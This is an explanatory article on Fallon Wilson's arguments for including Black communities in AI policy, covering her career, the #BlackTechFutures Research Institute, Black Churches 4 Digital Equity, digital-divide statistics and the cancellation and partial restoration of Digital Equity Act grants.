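# Fallon Wilson's arguments for including Black communities in AI policy and governance

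## Who Fallon Wilson is and how this work came to include AI

Fallon Wilson is an American social scientist and technology-policy advocate who argues that Black communities should help decide how companies and governments build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). She co-founded the #BlackTechFutures Research Institute, which studies technology in Black communities city by city. In January 2021 she became vice president of policy at the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council (MMTC), a national nonprofit that works on civil rights in communications. Her two main arguments are that knowledge of justice qualifies people to shape AI policy, whether or not they can build the technology, and that an AI economy cannot be fair while many Black households lack internet access, computers and digital skills.

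Wilson came to the subject from social science. "I'm a researcher, I don't code," she said in *Leading the Field*, an interview with Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their digital services, but she added that she could translate for her community.

### Terms that recur in Wilson's work

The digital divide is the gap between people who have internet access, devices and digital skills and people who do not. Wilson gives the example of a 70-year-old Black woman who has no computer at home and now has to live in a world with AI. Digital equity means that everyone has the access, devices and skills needed to take part in society and the economy. With these, someone who loses a job can apply for another online from home.

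Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats groups of people, arising from its data, design or use. A face-recognition program is biased, for example, if it wrongly matches Black people to police photographs more often than it does white people.

The field of public interest technology applies technology expertise for public benefit. For example, a programmer might rebuild a city's food-aid form so that people can fill it in on a phone. Wilson (2024) argued for a broader view of the field in *The Public Interest Technology Field Must Embrace Blackness, Faith & Justice*.

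Historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) in the United States, such as Stillman College in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, matter a great deal to Wilson, as do anchor institutions. An anchor institution is a lasting local body, such as a church, library or college, through which a community organises and receives services. For example, a church acts as an anchor institution when its volunteers help neighbours sign up for home internet after the Sunday service. Wilson uses "Black tech ecosystem" to mean the schools, colleges, companies, investors, governments and community bodies that together shape Black people's place in technology.

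### From a classroom in Nashville to a research institute

Wilson studied political science at Spelman College, an HBCU in Atlanta. She then earned a master's in political science and a doctorate in social service administration at the University of Chicago, according to the biography on Tech Policy Press' *Fallon S. Wilson* page. Her thesis was about learning environments where Black and Brown girls and trans girls could do well, and she expected to make a career of that.

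While she was writing it, the president of an HBCU asked her to teach a technology class. She told Code for America that she needed the money. The EDU Ledger's *#BlackTechFutures Builds Connection Between Technology, Equity, and HBCUs* identifies the college as American Baptist College in Nashville, where the civil-rights leader John Lewis had studied. The class coincided with the Arab Spring, the uprisings against governments across the Middle East and North Africa that began in late 2010. Wilson watched protesters organise with their phones and said this was the first time she saw how technology could serve democratic ends.

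Her second turning point was the 2016 Code for America Summit, a conference on technology in government, where she was one of only a few Black attendees. She concluded that a new world was taking shape around Black people without their involvement. Some organisations invested in Black founders and others taught coding, but in her account nobody was looking at how technology was changing life in Black neighbourhoods.

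Before she started the institute, Wilson helped found Black Tech Mecca, a think tank that rated cities on their investment in Black tech ecosystems, and served as its research director. She also worked as a fundraiser at American Baptist College and ran a consulting firm, as MMTC (2021) noted when it hired her. So she and others were already studying the whole ecosystem before the institute brought that approach to an HBCU.

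The earliest public record of Wilson discussing AI is from June 2019, when she spoke at TEDx Nashville, a locally organised event in the style of the TED conferences. The talk, "Stop Ignoring Black Women and Hear of Our Tech Prophecies", covered the digital divide, automation and AI, according to VentureBeat's *What a Black tech movement might look like*, a 2020 interview. She asked the audience to pay attention to researchers such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team. Word In Black, a Black news outlet that profiled Wilson in August 2023, described the talk as fifteen minutes of civil-rights history, scripture and "Black Joy". The talk, given more than three years before ChatGPT was released, also covered how a lack of diversity in technology companies leads to discriminatory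 algorithms.

The talk centred on a national Black tech ecosystem, which Wilson compared to Black Wall Street, the prosperous Black district of Tulsa that a white mob burned down in 1921, and to Wakanda, the technologically advanced African country of the Marvel comics. She did not expect technology companies to build it. At a conference that autumn she said corporate diversity programmes would never eradicate structural racism. In the summer of 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, she told VentureBeat that she was starting a National Black Tech Ecosystem Association to connect groups that were working in isolation. Her later biographies mention the institute but not the association.

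Wilson and Melissa Brown-Sims founded the institute in 2020. The Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship, gave Wilson and Stillman College nearly $400,000 for it, according to *The Insight* (2022), an interview with The Plug, a business outlet that covers Black technology. In its list of *Previous Grantees*, the foundation describes the grant's purpose as more diverse research on Black technology ecosystems and does not mention AI. Isaac McCoy, dean of Stillman's business school, told The EDU Ledger that the college took very little of the grant for itself.

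The institute started in Birmingham, Houston, Memphis and Nashville. Its researchers assess a city, partly with a Black Tech Ecosystem Index. They also find local leaders, teach them about the technology and connect them with a nearby HBCU or community college. Wilson told The EDU Ledger that she wanted people to understand biased algorithms well enough to "take up the charge with me or walk away knowing the effects".

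Even so, algorithmic bias was a small part of what she talked about in 2022. She told The EDU Ledger that predominantly white universities had made the subject popular and that the work was necessary, but Black people had many other problems with technology. Her examples were video medical appointments and shops that don't take cash, both of which shut out people who are offline. The same year, she described to The Plug the questions she hoped a national network could answer. Two of them directly concerned AI. One was what happens when "smart city" systems collect data on Black residents and pass it to the police, and the other was how to build datasets that would train machines to see Black people as more than a set of deficits.

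Stillman College then announced a $150,000 grant from the Mozilla Foundation to help HBCU teachers design courses on responsible AI, with work beginning in 2024. Wilson led the project with McCoy and the computer scientist Kevin Harris, and they intended the course materials to serve all 107 HBCU campuses. The institute has also expanded its work on religion through an exploratory project with Black religious communities, backed by the Luce Foundation. Siegel Family Endowment's *Tiauna Webb* page, about a 2025–2026 fellow, describes the institute's work helping those communities deal with AI in moral and cultural terms.

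### What MMTC does and who pays for it

MMTC opened in December 1986 and works on equal opportunity in broadcasting, telephone and internet services. It spends much of its effort arguing cases before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates those industries. It also trains law students and helps people buy and sell radio and television stations. When Wilson joined on 4 January 2021, MMTC gave her three areas of work. The first covered technology, data privacy, AI and civil rights, and the others were broadband access and diversity in media ownership. She later used the post to launch a national campaign, Black Churches 4 Digital Equity.

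MMTC's *2022 Annual Report* (2024) shows income of about $2.07 million, including $1.5 million from contributions and grants. Those totals do not separate telecom companies from other donors. Before Wilson arrived, The Intercept (2017) reported that MMTC had in earlier years drawn about a third of its budget from events sponsored by the industry. Comcast and AT&T each gave $100,000 for the 2017 summit, and Charter and Verizon each gave $75,000.

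Critics also object to MMTC's policy positions. In 2015 MMTC joined an industry lawsuit against net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all online traffic alike. It argued that the rules would deepen the digital divide by keeping cheaper kinds of service off the market. The Intercept (2015) pointed out that MMTC had recently taken two contradictory positions that both suited its funders, and judged that critics were right to call it a corporate front.

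This reporting is relevant to Wilson's case for broadband spending because internet providers stand to gain when public money pays for connections. However, none of it concerns Wilson, and sponsorship alone does not prove that sponsors chose MMTC's positions. Wilson is wary of corporate gifts. She told The Plug that companies always want a return on their investment and that HBCU presidents should read the fine print. She also said she works with companies on many projects.

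### Government roles and current posts

Wilson's federal roles were advisory. During Donald Trump's first term, the FCC under Chairman Ajit Pai appointed her to a working group of its Advisory Committee on Diversity and Digital Empowerment, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Announces Working Group Members of the Advisory Committee on Diversity*. MeriTalk's *FCC Chairman Names Diversity Panel Working Group Members* places her in the group on diversity in the technology sector. She was a member by 2020 and was still one in January 2021.

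The FCC renamed the committee the Communications Equity and Diversity Council in June 2021. On 13 January 2022 the FCC (2022) put Wilson in the council's Diversity and Equity Working Group as co-founder of a Nashville task force, not as an officer of MMTC. The notice lists her as an additional member of the working group rather than as a member of the council. Her Tech Policy Press biography calls her a former council member and lists her as chair of a subgroup on digital inclusion and anchor institutions, but gives no dates. According to the FCC's *Communications Equity and Diversity Council Meeting Minutes* (2023), three other people were leading the council's work on "non-traditional" anchor institutions by its last meeting under that charter, in June 2023.

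The council could only make recommendations. At that meeting it asked the FCC to encourage the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency to include such institutions in federal efforts to close the digital divide and to support their training in digital skills. Speakers had mentioned health clinics and faith-based organisations. In the FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel to Recharter Communications Equity and Diversity Council* (2023), the agency's chairwoman credited an earlier council report with informing its proceeding on discrimination in internet service.

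The council ended in January 2025 under a new FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, who told Congress that he had "terminated the FCC's DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] advisory group" (FCC, 2025). Four members of Congress have since introduced a bill that would require the FCC to restore the council, according to Community Networks' *New Law Would Force FCC To Restore Communications Equity And Diversity Council*.

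By 2020, Wilson sat on Tennessee's Future of Work Taskforce, chaired the HBCU Success Board of the state's higher-education commission and co-chaired Connected Nashville, the city's plan for using data and sensors in public services, according to PITUN2020's *Fallon Wilson* (2020), a conference biography. During the pandemic she launched Nashville's Digital Inclusion and Access Taskforce, which began a citywide study of who was offline. She later joined the Digital Opportunity Taskforce of the state's economic development department. Her biographies credit these bodies with plans and studies but mention no power to make rules or spend public money.

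Wilson also presented research to Congress in coordination with Barbara Lee and Emanuel Cleaver, who then co-chaired the Congressional Black Caucus's technology initiative. She proposed building Black tech ecosystems with federal funding from the main broadband construction programme, the Digital Equity Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. The caucus can promote such a plan, but only the full Congress can legislate, and federal agencies and states distribute most of the money.

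MMTC's *Staff* page still listed Wilson as vice president of policy in July 2026. This is good but not conclusive evidence that she still held the post, because the same entry describes her as a current member of the FCC committee that changed its name in 2021. The institute was active in the 2025–2026 fellowship year. Stillman College's *Stillman Team Honored with Anthem Award* (2024) called Wilson a senior fellow in digital and race studies, and no later announcement confirms or ends that title.

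### The record of Wilson's views

Wilson's statements come from essays, interviews and talks. The essays include *On Building Social Justice Tech Pathways for Black Students*, from around the time she joined MMTC; one from 2023 on the Black tech ecosystem; and the April 2024 essay on public interest technology. The interviews run from 2020 to about 2024. The talks begin with TEDx in 2019 and continue to a May 2024 podcast about AI, FLC's *Black Tech Futures*. Most of what she has said about AI dates from 2022 to 2024, when the FCC council still met and the federal government was still preparing to spend money on digital equity.

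## Why Wilson says AI policy needs people who understand justice

Wilson gives her fullest statement on who should shape AI policy in an April 2024 essay on public interest technology. She argues that people can fight discrimination in a technology without knowing how to build it, and that the field should value organising and knowledge of social justice as highly as engineering.

### The argument of the 2024 essay

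Wilson draws on three cases. The first is the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a union A. Philip Randolph founded in 1925 for the Black men who served passengers on overnight trains. White unions refused to admit these men, and the Brotherhood helped improve their finances and health. Wilson calls the porters "experts in justice" and notes that they could organise without knowing that a powerful locomotive of the time needed an unusually large firebox.

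Wilson's next case is the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. Jo Ann Robinson, president of the Women's Political Council, launched it in 1955 with the help of Edgar Nixon, a porter who led the Brotherhood's local chapter. Neither needed to know how a bus worked to start the boycott. They chose Rosa Parks as its public face, and the city's Black residents stayed off the buses for a year. Wilson focuses on Robinson because accounts of the boycott usually start with Martin Luther King Jr.

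In 2014 the Rev. Jesse Jackson, who had studied sociology and divinity, went to Silicon Valley and demanded that Google, Apple and other companies publish the racial make-up of their workforces. (Wilson calls him Jesse Jackson Jr., but that is his son, a former congressman.) The companies released their figures, and Wilson credits Jackson with opening the way to a decade of corporate diversity programmes.

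Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In each case, people with no engineering training changed how an industry treated Black people.
2. They managed it because they recognised injustice and knew how to organise against it.
3. AI resembles trains and buses in the way that matters: it is a new technology that can carry discrimination into everyday life.
4. So people who understand justice can help govern AI without technical training, and those who run and fund public interest technology should treat them as experts.

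Wilson calls understanding technology "secondary" to understanding justice in a heading of her essay, but in the text below it she asks for "as much emphasis" on organising as on engineering. Her cases support equal emphasis better than the claim that technology is secondary. The three successful campaigns she describes show that campaigners can sometimes do without technical knowledge, but not that such knowledge matters less, because she picked campaigns that worked and didn't look for any that failed for lack of it.

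Wilson also dismisses technology leaders' warnings about existential risk from AI as fear-mongering. The four steps of her argument don't depend on this view, so someone who takes those warnings seriously could still want porters and pastors included in AI policy discussions.

### Whom the usual definition leaves out

Wilson trained as a social worker, and she asks whether a field defined by technology expertise has room for her. She also sees a racial effect. If the field admits people on technical credentials, it will recruit from a pool where Black people are underrepresented. According to Pew figures she cites, Black students earned 7% of bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and Black workers held 9% of jobs in those fields. About 14% of Americans are Black.

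The definition she quotes is broader than she suggests, since it covers study as well as application. A sociologist who studies how a city uses face recognition is studying technology for the public good, and Wilson's biography on Tech Policy Press describes her as a public interest technologist. Her complaint is stronger on money and jobs. She writes that many people in the field are former executives or engineers at large technology companies. A definition that mentions only technology expertise gives a foundation little reason to pay a community organiser.

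Wilson told Code for America that Black women were doing this work long before anyone named the field. One of her examples is Ida B. Wells, the journalist who collected data on lynchings.

Other writers have since made similar arguments about expertise. In *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) treat ethical AI as a question of power, belief and timing as well as technical design.

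### The harms Wilson has in mind

The essay doesn't work through an example of a biased algorithm. Wilson is more specific in her interviews, where policing comes up repeatedly. When Code for America asked her what a Black tech future should look like, she began by saying it isn't robot dogs that police departments use for surveillance. She described the dogs as designed at MIT, though the best-known model comes from Boston Dynamics, a company that started there.

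Wilson is more specific about her concern that "smart city" data will reach the police. She told The Plug that cities collect the data to ease traffic, then use it to track Black and brown people out of neighbourhoods. She had co-chaired Nashville's smart-city plan, but she named no city in the interview, so her account describes a risk rather than a documented case. The worry is common. *Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025) reports that few Black women support police use of AI.

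Wilson calls discriminatory software the "New Jim Code," a term borrowed from Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton. Benjamin uses it for technology that looks neutral but reproduces racial inequality. The term plays on Jim Crow, the laws that enforced segregation in the American South. *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an interview with Benjamin from a civil-rights conference.

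Wilson has tended to trace this bias to programmers, telling Code for America that machines are "no worse than the people who program them". On that view, hiring more Black engineers should help a good deal, but a diverse team can still train a model on skewed records. The founder of Onyx Impact, which studies AI, told Tate (2026) that the danger comes from the history in the data. A model trained on old lending records, for instance, may turn down the same kinds of people whom banks used to turn down, no matter who wrote the code.

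Wilson also objects that data show Black people only as deficits. A city may hold many records of a Black neighbourhood's arrests, evictions and unpaid bills, but almost none of its choirs, businesses or family recipes. Even if each record were accurate, together they would give a badly lopsided picture of the neighbourhood.

By 2025 Wilson was also talking about how AI is produced. She told Word In Black (2025) that young people at a church event would learn about AI's carbon footprint, its use of fresh water and the Kenyan workers who earn very little for labelling data. She called their work "enslaved labor", which goes further than the low pay she described. These workers resemble the porters more than anyone else in her account does, because both groups could see their own wages and hours and could organise around them.

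### Black joy datasets

To remedy deficit data, Wilson proposes a "Black joy dataset" that would train machines to recognise more of Black life. She told The Plug that her institute puts Black joy into practice by placing Black people at the centre of its research design, methods and interventions. The institute's name includes a hashtag to make its work searchable, so that people a century from now could use the archive as data on how Black people lived.

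In 2025 she told Word In Black that today's AI systems don't understand how Black people clean house, season food or do their hair. She gave the example of an 85-year-old grandmother who may never use an image generator such as Midjourney, but whose stories could go into a dataset. "I think she can help us build the data set," Wilson said. This applies the essay's argument to data, because the grandmother contributes knowledge and needs no technical skill.

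In 2022 Wilson presented Black joy datasets as a question for a national network to answer, and she has not settled who would own the recordings or which models would use them. Scale is also a problem, because developers train large models on so much text that a few thousand oral histories might barely change the result. The stories might be more useful as a test. Researchers could ask a model about hair care or Sunday dinner and have the grandmothers mark its answers.

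Ownership also matters because it affects who profits from data. In June 2024, Wilson told Word In Black that she hoped to hear Black children refuse to give TikTok their data for free, because it was worth money to them. Similarly, if a grandmother gives her stories to a public dataset, a company could train a model on them and sell the result back to her family. Some critics would add that better data can also make surveillance more effective. Wilson's principle seems to require that contributors have a say in how their data is used and a share of any profit.

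### Why Wilson starts with churches and HBCUs

Wilson says people who want a movement that includes Black Americans should go to Black churches, even if the congregations know nothing about AI. Her reasons are partly practical. "Who has access to the people? Who will mobilize the masses?" she asked Word In Black. Churches already have members, buildings and weekly meetings.

In the essay, Wilson also draws on history, describing Black churches and HBCUs as "counter-public" networks, places where people shut out of wider society could argue, plan and lead among themselves. She thinks Black people still feel safe and are still seen as leaders there. She adds that preachers have a skill technology policy needs, because every week they use stories and images to explain things nobody can see. Her example is a future sermon on Ezekiel's valley of dry bones, in which the preacher asks how robots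 would need to be programmed to be loving to Black people.

HBCUs would add research and teaching. Wilson told The Plug that HBCUs have always had to think about justice because unjust systems affected their students. She called them the vanguard of a movement for technology ethics. Hyams and Styles (2026), in *AI is the most important civil and human rights issue*, also want HBCUs to lead on AI. Hyams teaches at Huston-Tillotson University, an HBCU in Texas.

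However, a church doesn't fully represent its community. Many Black Americans don't belong to one, and pastors don't necessarily share their congregations' views. Wilson also wants Black women and Black trans women to lead, which some congregations would resist. She concedes part of this in the essay, calling the historic institutions "imperfect, complicated, and sticky". An agency that consulted only pastors would hear from the best-organised part of the Black public and could easily assume that the rest agreed.

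### Black Churches 4 Digital Equity

The coalition that Wilson leads is the main practical test of this idea. MMTC and six Black church nonprofits started it in May 2021 as Black Churches 4 Broadband, according to Black Churches 4 Digital Equity's *The Inaugural 2024 Juneteenth National Digital Equity Bible Study* (2024), a toolkit for congregations. The Washington Informer reported that by mid-2024 the coalition had partnered with 50 churches and church nonprofits in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and involved more than 400 church leaders.

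The coalition's first campaign was for a permanent federal subsidy for home internet. Hundreds of religious and civil-rights leaders signed a letter to Vice President Kamala Harris, and congregations emailed, tweeted and phoned. Congress then created the Affordable Connectivity Program, which took $30 a month off a qualifying household's bill. The coalition says Congress was responding to people coming together. The campaign may have helped, but the subsidy was part of President Biden's infrastructure bill, which had many other backers. The subsidy also benefited internet providers, and MMTC has taken sponsorship from that industry.

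The coalition then held events to sign people up. According to its toolkit, 30 events in 2022 drew 2,000 people and led to 1,000 applications. In 2023, events in 15 cities reached 6,950 people in person. The coalition's direct share of enrolment was tiny, since more than 20 million Americans came to rely on the subsidy. Congress did not renew the funding, and the programme ended on 1 June 2024. Wilson told Word In Black that the churches now had to "unsign" the people they had helped.

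That month the coalition held its first national Bible study on digital equity. It chose Juneteenth, the 19 June holiday that marks the end of slavery, as the date. Hundreds took part, at Greater Grace Temple in Detroit and on Zoom. The lesson repeats Wilson's stories of the porters and the boycott almost word for word, pairs them with the verse from James that faith without works is dead, and includes a question about what the congregation could do about local internet access.

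The rest of the toolkit helps churches act on their states' plans for digital equity. It has local figures and links to public programmes for 12 states and Washington, D.C., and refers churches elsewhere to a list of state plans. A small church might share its Wi-Fi at weekends or hand out a survey on what keeps people offline, while one with more money and volunteers might run classes or give one-to-one help. Wilson said that churches would watch how states spent federal digital-equity money and would apply for grants themselves.

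Pastors should check the toolkit's figures on internet access before using them in sermons. According to the toolkit, 62% of African Americans in the rural Black South lack home internet, compared with 82% of all Americans. These are almost certainly the shares with home internet, since Wilson's essay gives the share without it as 38%.

AI was a small part of the 2024 materials and a much larger part a year later. The organisers renamed the event the Digital Opportunity Bible Study and built it around jobs in an AI-driven economy, as The Washington Informer reported in 2025. The programme on the Black Churches 4 Digital Equity website (2025) listed workshops on AI, data privacy and cybersecurity.

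The broadband campaign shows that churches can take a clear demand to Congress. The demand to keep paying the $30 is easy to explain from a pulpit and easy for a politician to accept or refuse. As announced, the 2025 programme taught skills and ethics but didn't ask congregations to back a particular AI rule, so the coalition hasn't yet shown that the same method works for AI.

### Who sits on AI policy bodies

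Wilson's public comments in 2025 were mostly about jobs, skills and datasets. She said less about who should be appointed to federal or state AI bodies. In March 2025, MMTC responded to the White House's request for advice on a national AI plan. Its *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025) has sections on "multi-perspective AI", workforce development and regulation, but MMTC filed it as an organisation, so it is weaker evidence of Wilson's own views. Anyone could respond, and the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments, but the administration decided which advice to follow.

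In Tennessee, where Wilson has sat on several state bodies, the General Assembly's *HB2325* set up an advisory council on AI and lets the governor appoint seven of its members. The bill suggests backgrounds for them, including local government, higher education, business, AI development and the state bureau of investigation. Most people with these backgrounds would not be engineers, so the list is consistent with half of Wilson's argument, that AI policy needs more than technical experts. But it includes a police agency and no civil-rights or community group. Because the backgrounds are only suggestions, a governor could still appoint someone like Wilson.

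A case in Canada suggests how governments might misuse her argument. Critics of the country's AI task force wrote in Policy Options (2025) that, after they complained about representation, the government added one Black member, a university student without substantive expertise in AI. They wanted "qualified" Black members and pointed to the many Black experts in Canadian technology. Wilson would count more kinds of people as qualified. But if a government may call anyone an expert in justice, it can fill the seat with someone who has neither technical knowledge nor a community's support. The porters' union chose its leaders, and Wilson's proposal would be harder to abuse if churches, colleges and civil-rights groups likewise nominated their own members.

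The demand for representation continues. BlackPressUSA's *Responsible AI Development Requires a Seat at the Table for Black America* (2026), published in September without a personal byline, says Black Americans have little representation where AI is being shaped.

### How well the bus comparison fits AI

A Black passenger in Montgomery in 1955 knew the rule because the driver enforced it in front of everyone, but a person turned down by hiring software sees only a rejection. The reason might be race, a missing qualification or a badly scanned CV, and comparing results with a few friends won't show which.

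An auditor can test whether CV-screening software discriminates by race by sending it many copies of the same CV and changing only the name. Suppose it passes 60 of every 100 copies with a name common among white Americans and 45 of every 100 with a name common among Black Americans. If there are enough copies to rule out chance, the 15-point gap is evidence of discrimination that no single applicant could have seen. Designing such a test takes some statistical skill and access to the software.

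When auditors study real decisions instead of made-up applicants, they also need to know people's race. Without that information, an average can hide a racial disparity. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* reports that the national rate of overdose deaths fell by 4% in 2023, while the rate among Black adults rose to about 49 per 100,000, nearly 50% above the white rate. Similarly, a company that reports only its software's overall accuracy can conceal a racial gap or fail to notice it.

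The people who do the measuring don't have to be engineers, though. Wells counted lynchings as a journalist, and she is probably a better model for AI campaigners than the boycott's leaders, because she had to gather evidence of a pattern before she could make others face it. The scholar Charlton McIlwain is a present-day example. His biography at Howard University lists both a report on how to audit race-targeted digital advertising and his work as an expert witness in federal cases about racial targeting in mortgage lending.

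The boycott also needed lawyers, whom Wilson leaves out when mentioning the Supreme Court case in passing. Fred Gray and his colleagues brought that case, *Browder v. Gayle*, and the court's ruling ended segregated seating on Montgomery's buses. Robinson and Nixon needed the lawyers' help but didn't have to become lawyers themselves. This fits Wilson's view reasonably well if auditors take the lawyers' place, with the people who face discrimination deciding what to fight and specialists helping them prove the discrimination.

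Jackson's campaign gives Wilson a reply to the problem of hidden discrimination. Outsiders couldn't see Google's personnel files either, and Jackson, a minister with no technical training, got the company to release its figures. But those figures already existed, because large American employers have to report the race of their staff to the federal government. A company may never have tested its algorithm for racial bias, and may not know the race of the people it scores. Campaigners then have to demand a new test and specify which groups and decisions it should cover and how large a gap they will accept. Knowledge of justice qualifies them to make those choices, but not to judge whether the company ran the test properly or chose a flattering sample.

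Disclosure also changed less than Jackson's supporters hoped. Wilson writes that the diversity programmes that followed lasted until the recent turn against affirmative action, and she had said in 2019 such programmes would never end structural racism. So the Jackson case supports her claim that non-engineers can force companies to reveal information. It is much weaker evidence for her claim that technical knowledge comes second, because somebody still has to check the numbers, including after the publicity fades.

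The Rev. Anthony Evans, president of the National Black Church Initiative, told The Washington Informer in 2024 that Black Americans should fund their own agency to monitor the growth of technology. Such an agency could hire software auditors and let the people the software affects decide what the auditors test.

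## Internet access, skills and jobs as conditions for a fair AI economy

A carefully audited AI system is of little use to someone who can't get online. In her April 2024 essay, Wilson wrote that an AI future requires digital equity, which in turn requires racial equity. She accused people who work on AI regulation of assuming that everyone already has fast internet, a computer and the skills to use AI.

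Wilson asks how anyone can build an AI world of abundance when Black and brown communities lack its foundation. Her claim is about fairness. Taken literally, it would be false, because companies have built and sold AI while millions of Americans are offline. Her argument holds only if people need a connection, a device and some skill to share in AI's benefits, and if being offline doesn't protect them from its harms. The harms clearly do reach people who are offline. A warehouse packer who has never used a chatbot, for example, can still lose work to a robot. The benefits depend less on home internet than Wilson implies, since someone with only a phone can use a chatbot, although it's harder to write a CV or take a course on a phone.

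Wilson's claim about race seems to be that programmes which ignore race will leave a racial gap. That is true only if Black households are offline more often than white households with similar incomes. If she uses "racial equity" to mean only that Black people must have equal access, her claim is true by definition.

There is some evidence that income didn't explain the whole gap in home internet access between Black and white households, at least in 2016. Canty and Turner Lee (2026), in *Cutting race considerations from the Digital Equity Act undermines its aim*, cite a 2016 study of households earning less than $20,000 a year, in which 58% of white households had internet at home, compared with 50% of Black households. Part of the explanation may be digital redlining, in which internet providers invest less in poor and Black neighbourhoods or offer them slower service. The Markup's *Digital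 Redlining and the Black Rural South* (2023) also lists limited federal funding and inaccurate data on where broadband is available as causes. But 42% of the poor white households had no internet at home either, and a programme for poor households of every race would reach many of the people Wilson worries about.

### The figures on access and skills

Wilson (2023) wrote in *Critical Moment Arrives for Achieving an Equitable Digital Future* that 29% of Black adults had no home internet connection, and that 65% had a computer at home, compared with 80% of white adults. She also wrote that half of Black workers had limited or no digital skills. The internet and computer figures probably come from a Pew survey published in July 2021, and the skills figure from a 2020 National Skills Coalition study. McKinsey's *Closing the digital divide in Black America* cites both.

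Wilson has given several different figures for the share of Black Americans who are offline. The institute's application to a competition for social ventures, on MIT Solve's *#BlackTechFutures Research Institute* page, gives a figure from around 2021. An analysis of Census Bureau survey data on the Benton Institute website gives a higher one.

| Share | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
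| 33% | Black people without the internet | MIT Solve application |
| 29% | Black adults without a home connection | 2022 interview with The Plug; 2023 essay |
| 31% | Black Americans without the internet | 2024 essay |
| 38% | Black people in the rural South without home internet | 2024 essay |
| 40% | Black Americans without fixed, high-speed broadband at home | Benton Institute website |

These figures don't show a trend, because they measure different things. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major Federal Funding to Close the Digital Divide* describes the 29% as people without broadband at home, so some of them may have had a slower connection or a phone plan. The 40% is higher because it counts people who rely on mobile data or a slow line as lacking a connection. On the same measure, 28% of white Americans lack a connection, a gap of 12 percentage points. The 38% applies only to the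 South, and Capital B, a Black news outlet, attributes it to Dominique Harrison's study of 152 counties in ten states.

The 29% figure is also old. If it comes from the 2021 survey, Pew collected it before the federal internet subsidy began. The subsidy has now ended, so home access may well have risen and then fallen since the survey.

Wilson wrote that broadband is available to 74% of Black residents of rural America and 96% of all Americans. The second group includes city dwellers of every race, so the 22-point difference combines the effects of race and rural location. She would need the figure for white rural residents to separate the two.

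Wilson reported that 63% of Black adults see a lack of high-speed internet as a major disadvantage in connecting with doctors. The figure measures opinion, not how many people lack access. She also wrote that Black Americans were 35% less likely than white Americans to use telehealth (medical appointments by video or phone). If 20 of every 100 white patients used it, 13 of every 100 Black patients would.

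### Grading four cities

The institute created its Black Tech Ecosystem Index partly because mayors can't tell from national averages what to fix. Its researchers used 57 indicators and 160 metrics to assign letter grades to Houston, Nashville, Birmingham and Memphis. Stillman College's *Stillman BTF Institute to host digital infrastructure learning event this week* (2023) announced public presentations of the results that April. Each city also received a report that named local groups already working on the digital divide and recommended ways to use federal money.

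The index covers much more than internet access. Wilson told The Plug that an ecosystem approach has to look at whether public high schools have computer science teachers, who teaches science and technology in colleges, and whether Black founders can raise capital. This breadth is justified because a city could connect every home and still have no local employer willing to hire the people it trained.

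A single grade can hide a city's weaknesses. Suppose a city scores 90 out of 100 for its colleges and 40 for home internet. If the two count equally, the average is 65, a D on the usual American scale. If colleges count for three quarters of the grade, the result is 77.5, a C, even though home internet access is the same. Neither Wilson's 2023 essay nor Stillman's announcement gives the cities' grades or the weights behind them, so a mayor would need the full report to know whether to spend money on internet access or teaching.

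Wilson also wanted residents to help decide local technology issues. In the MIT Solve application, the institute proposed an automated tool to collect Black residents' opinions on issues such as how their city should spend federal broadband money.

### What happened to the federal money

Wilson wanted states to spend the money from two federal programmes fairly. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD) had $42.45 billion, chiefly to extend networks to places with poor service or none. The Digital Equity Act had $2.75 billion to help people use those networks. It set aside $60 million for states to write plans, $1.44 billion for them to carry the plans out, and $1.25 billion for competitive grants to organisations. Wilson cared about the smaller programme as well because a family living beside a new fibre line can still be offline if it can't afford the bill or has no computer.

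BEAD still exists, but the Commerce Department changed its rules under what it called the "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms. The department says this recovered $21 billion, about half the total, according to Telecompaper's *US adds USD 21 bln to BEAD funds to eradicate digital divide*. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs both programmes, said states could apply for the unused money to reach places that earlier rounds had missed. This could help the rural South, but the money is still mainly for building networks. Local groups in Mississippi asked the state to do more on affordability and equity within the new federal rules, according to Children's Defense Fund's *As Comment Window Closes, CDF-SRO, Mississippians Urge BEAM*.

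The Digital Equity Act has fared much worse, and Wilson's institute was among those that lost funding. On 6 January 2025, NTIA recommended the institute for a competitive grant of nearly $12 million over four years. The institute planned to work with HBCUs and Black churches in nine states, Washington, D.C., and the US Virgin Islands to open hubs with fast internet and computers, teach technology courses and help people find jobs. On 8 May, President Trump called the act racist and unconstitutional and said he was ending it. *Digital Equity Advocates Rally to Restore Funds, Sustain Their Work* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Wilson received a one-sentence email on 20 May cancelling the awards. "I will pivot, I will scale down, but the work continues," she said.

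The dispute was about race. Racial and ethnic minorities were one of eight groups that the act listed as often facing barriers. The others included veterans, older people, rural residents and people on low incomes. Senator Ted Cruz had argued in November 2024 that it violated the Fifth Amendment to consider the race of the people a grant would serve. Supporters of the act replied that a president can't cancel money that Congress has approved.

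The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit that had also expected a grant, sued in October 2025. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with each side in part in his 15 July opinion in *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Donald Trump* (2026). He ruled that the competitive programme could continue, but only without the provisions on race and ethnicity. The Commerce Department then agreed to reopen applications in December 2026, and Neenan (2026) reported in late October, in *NTIA ‘On Track’ for December Digital Equity Funding Round*, that the department was keeping to that schedule.

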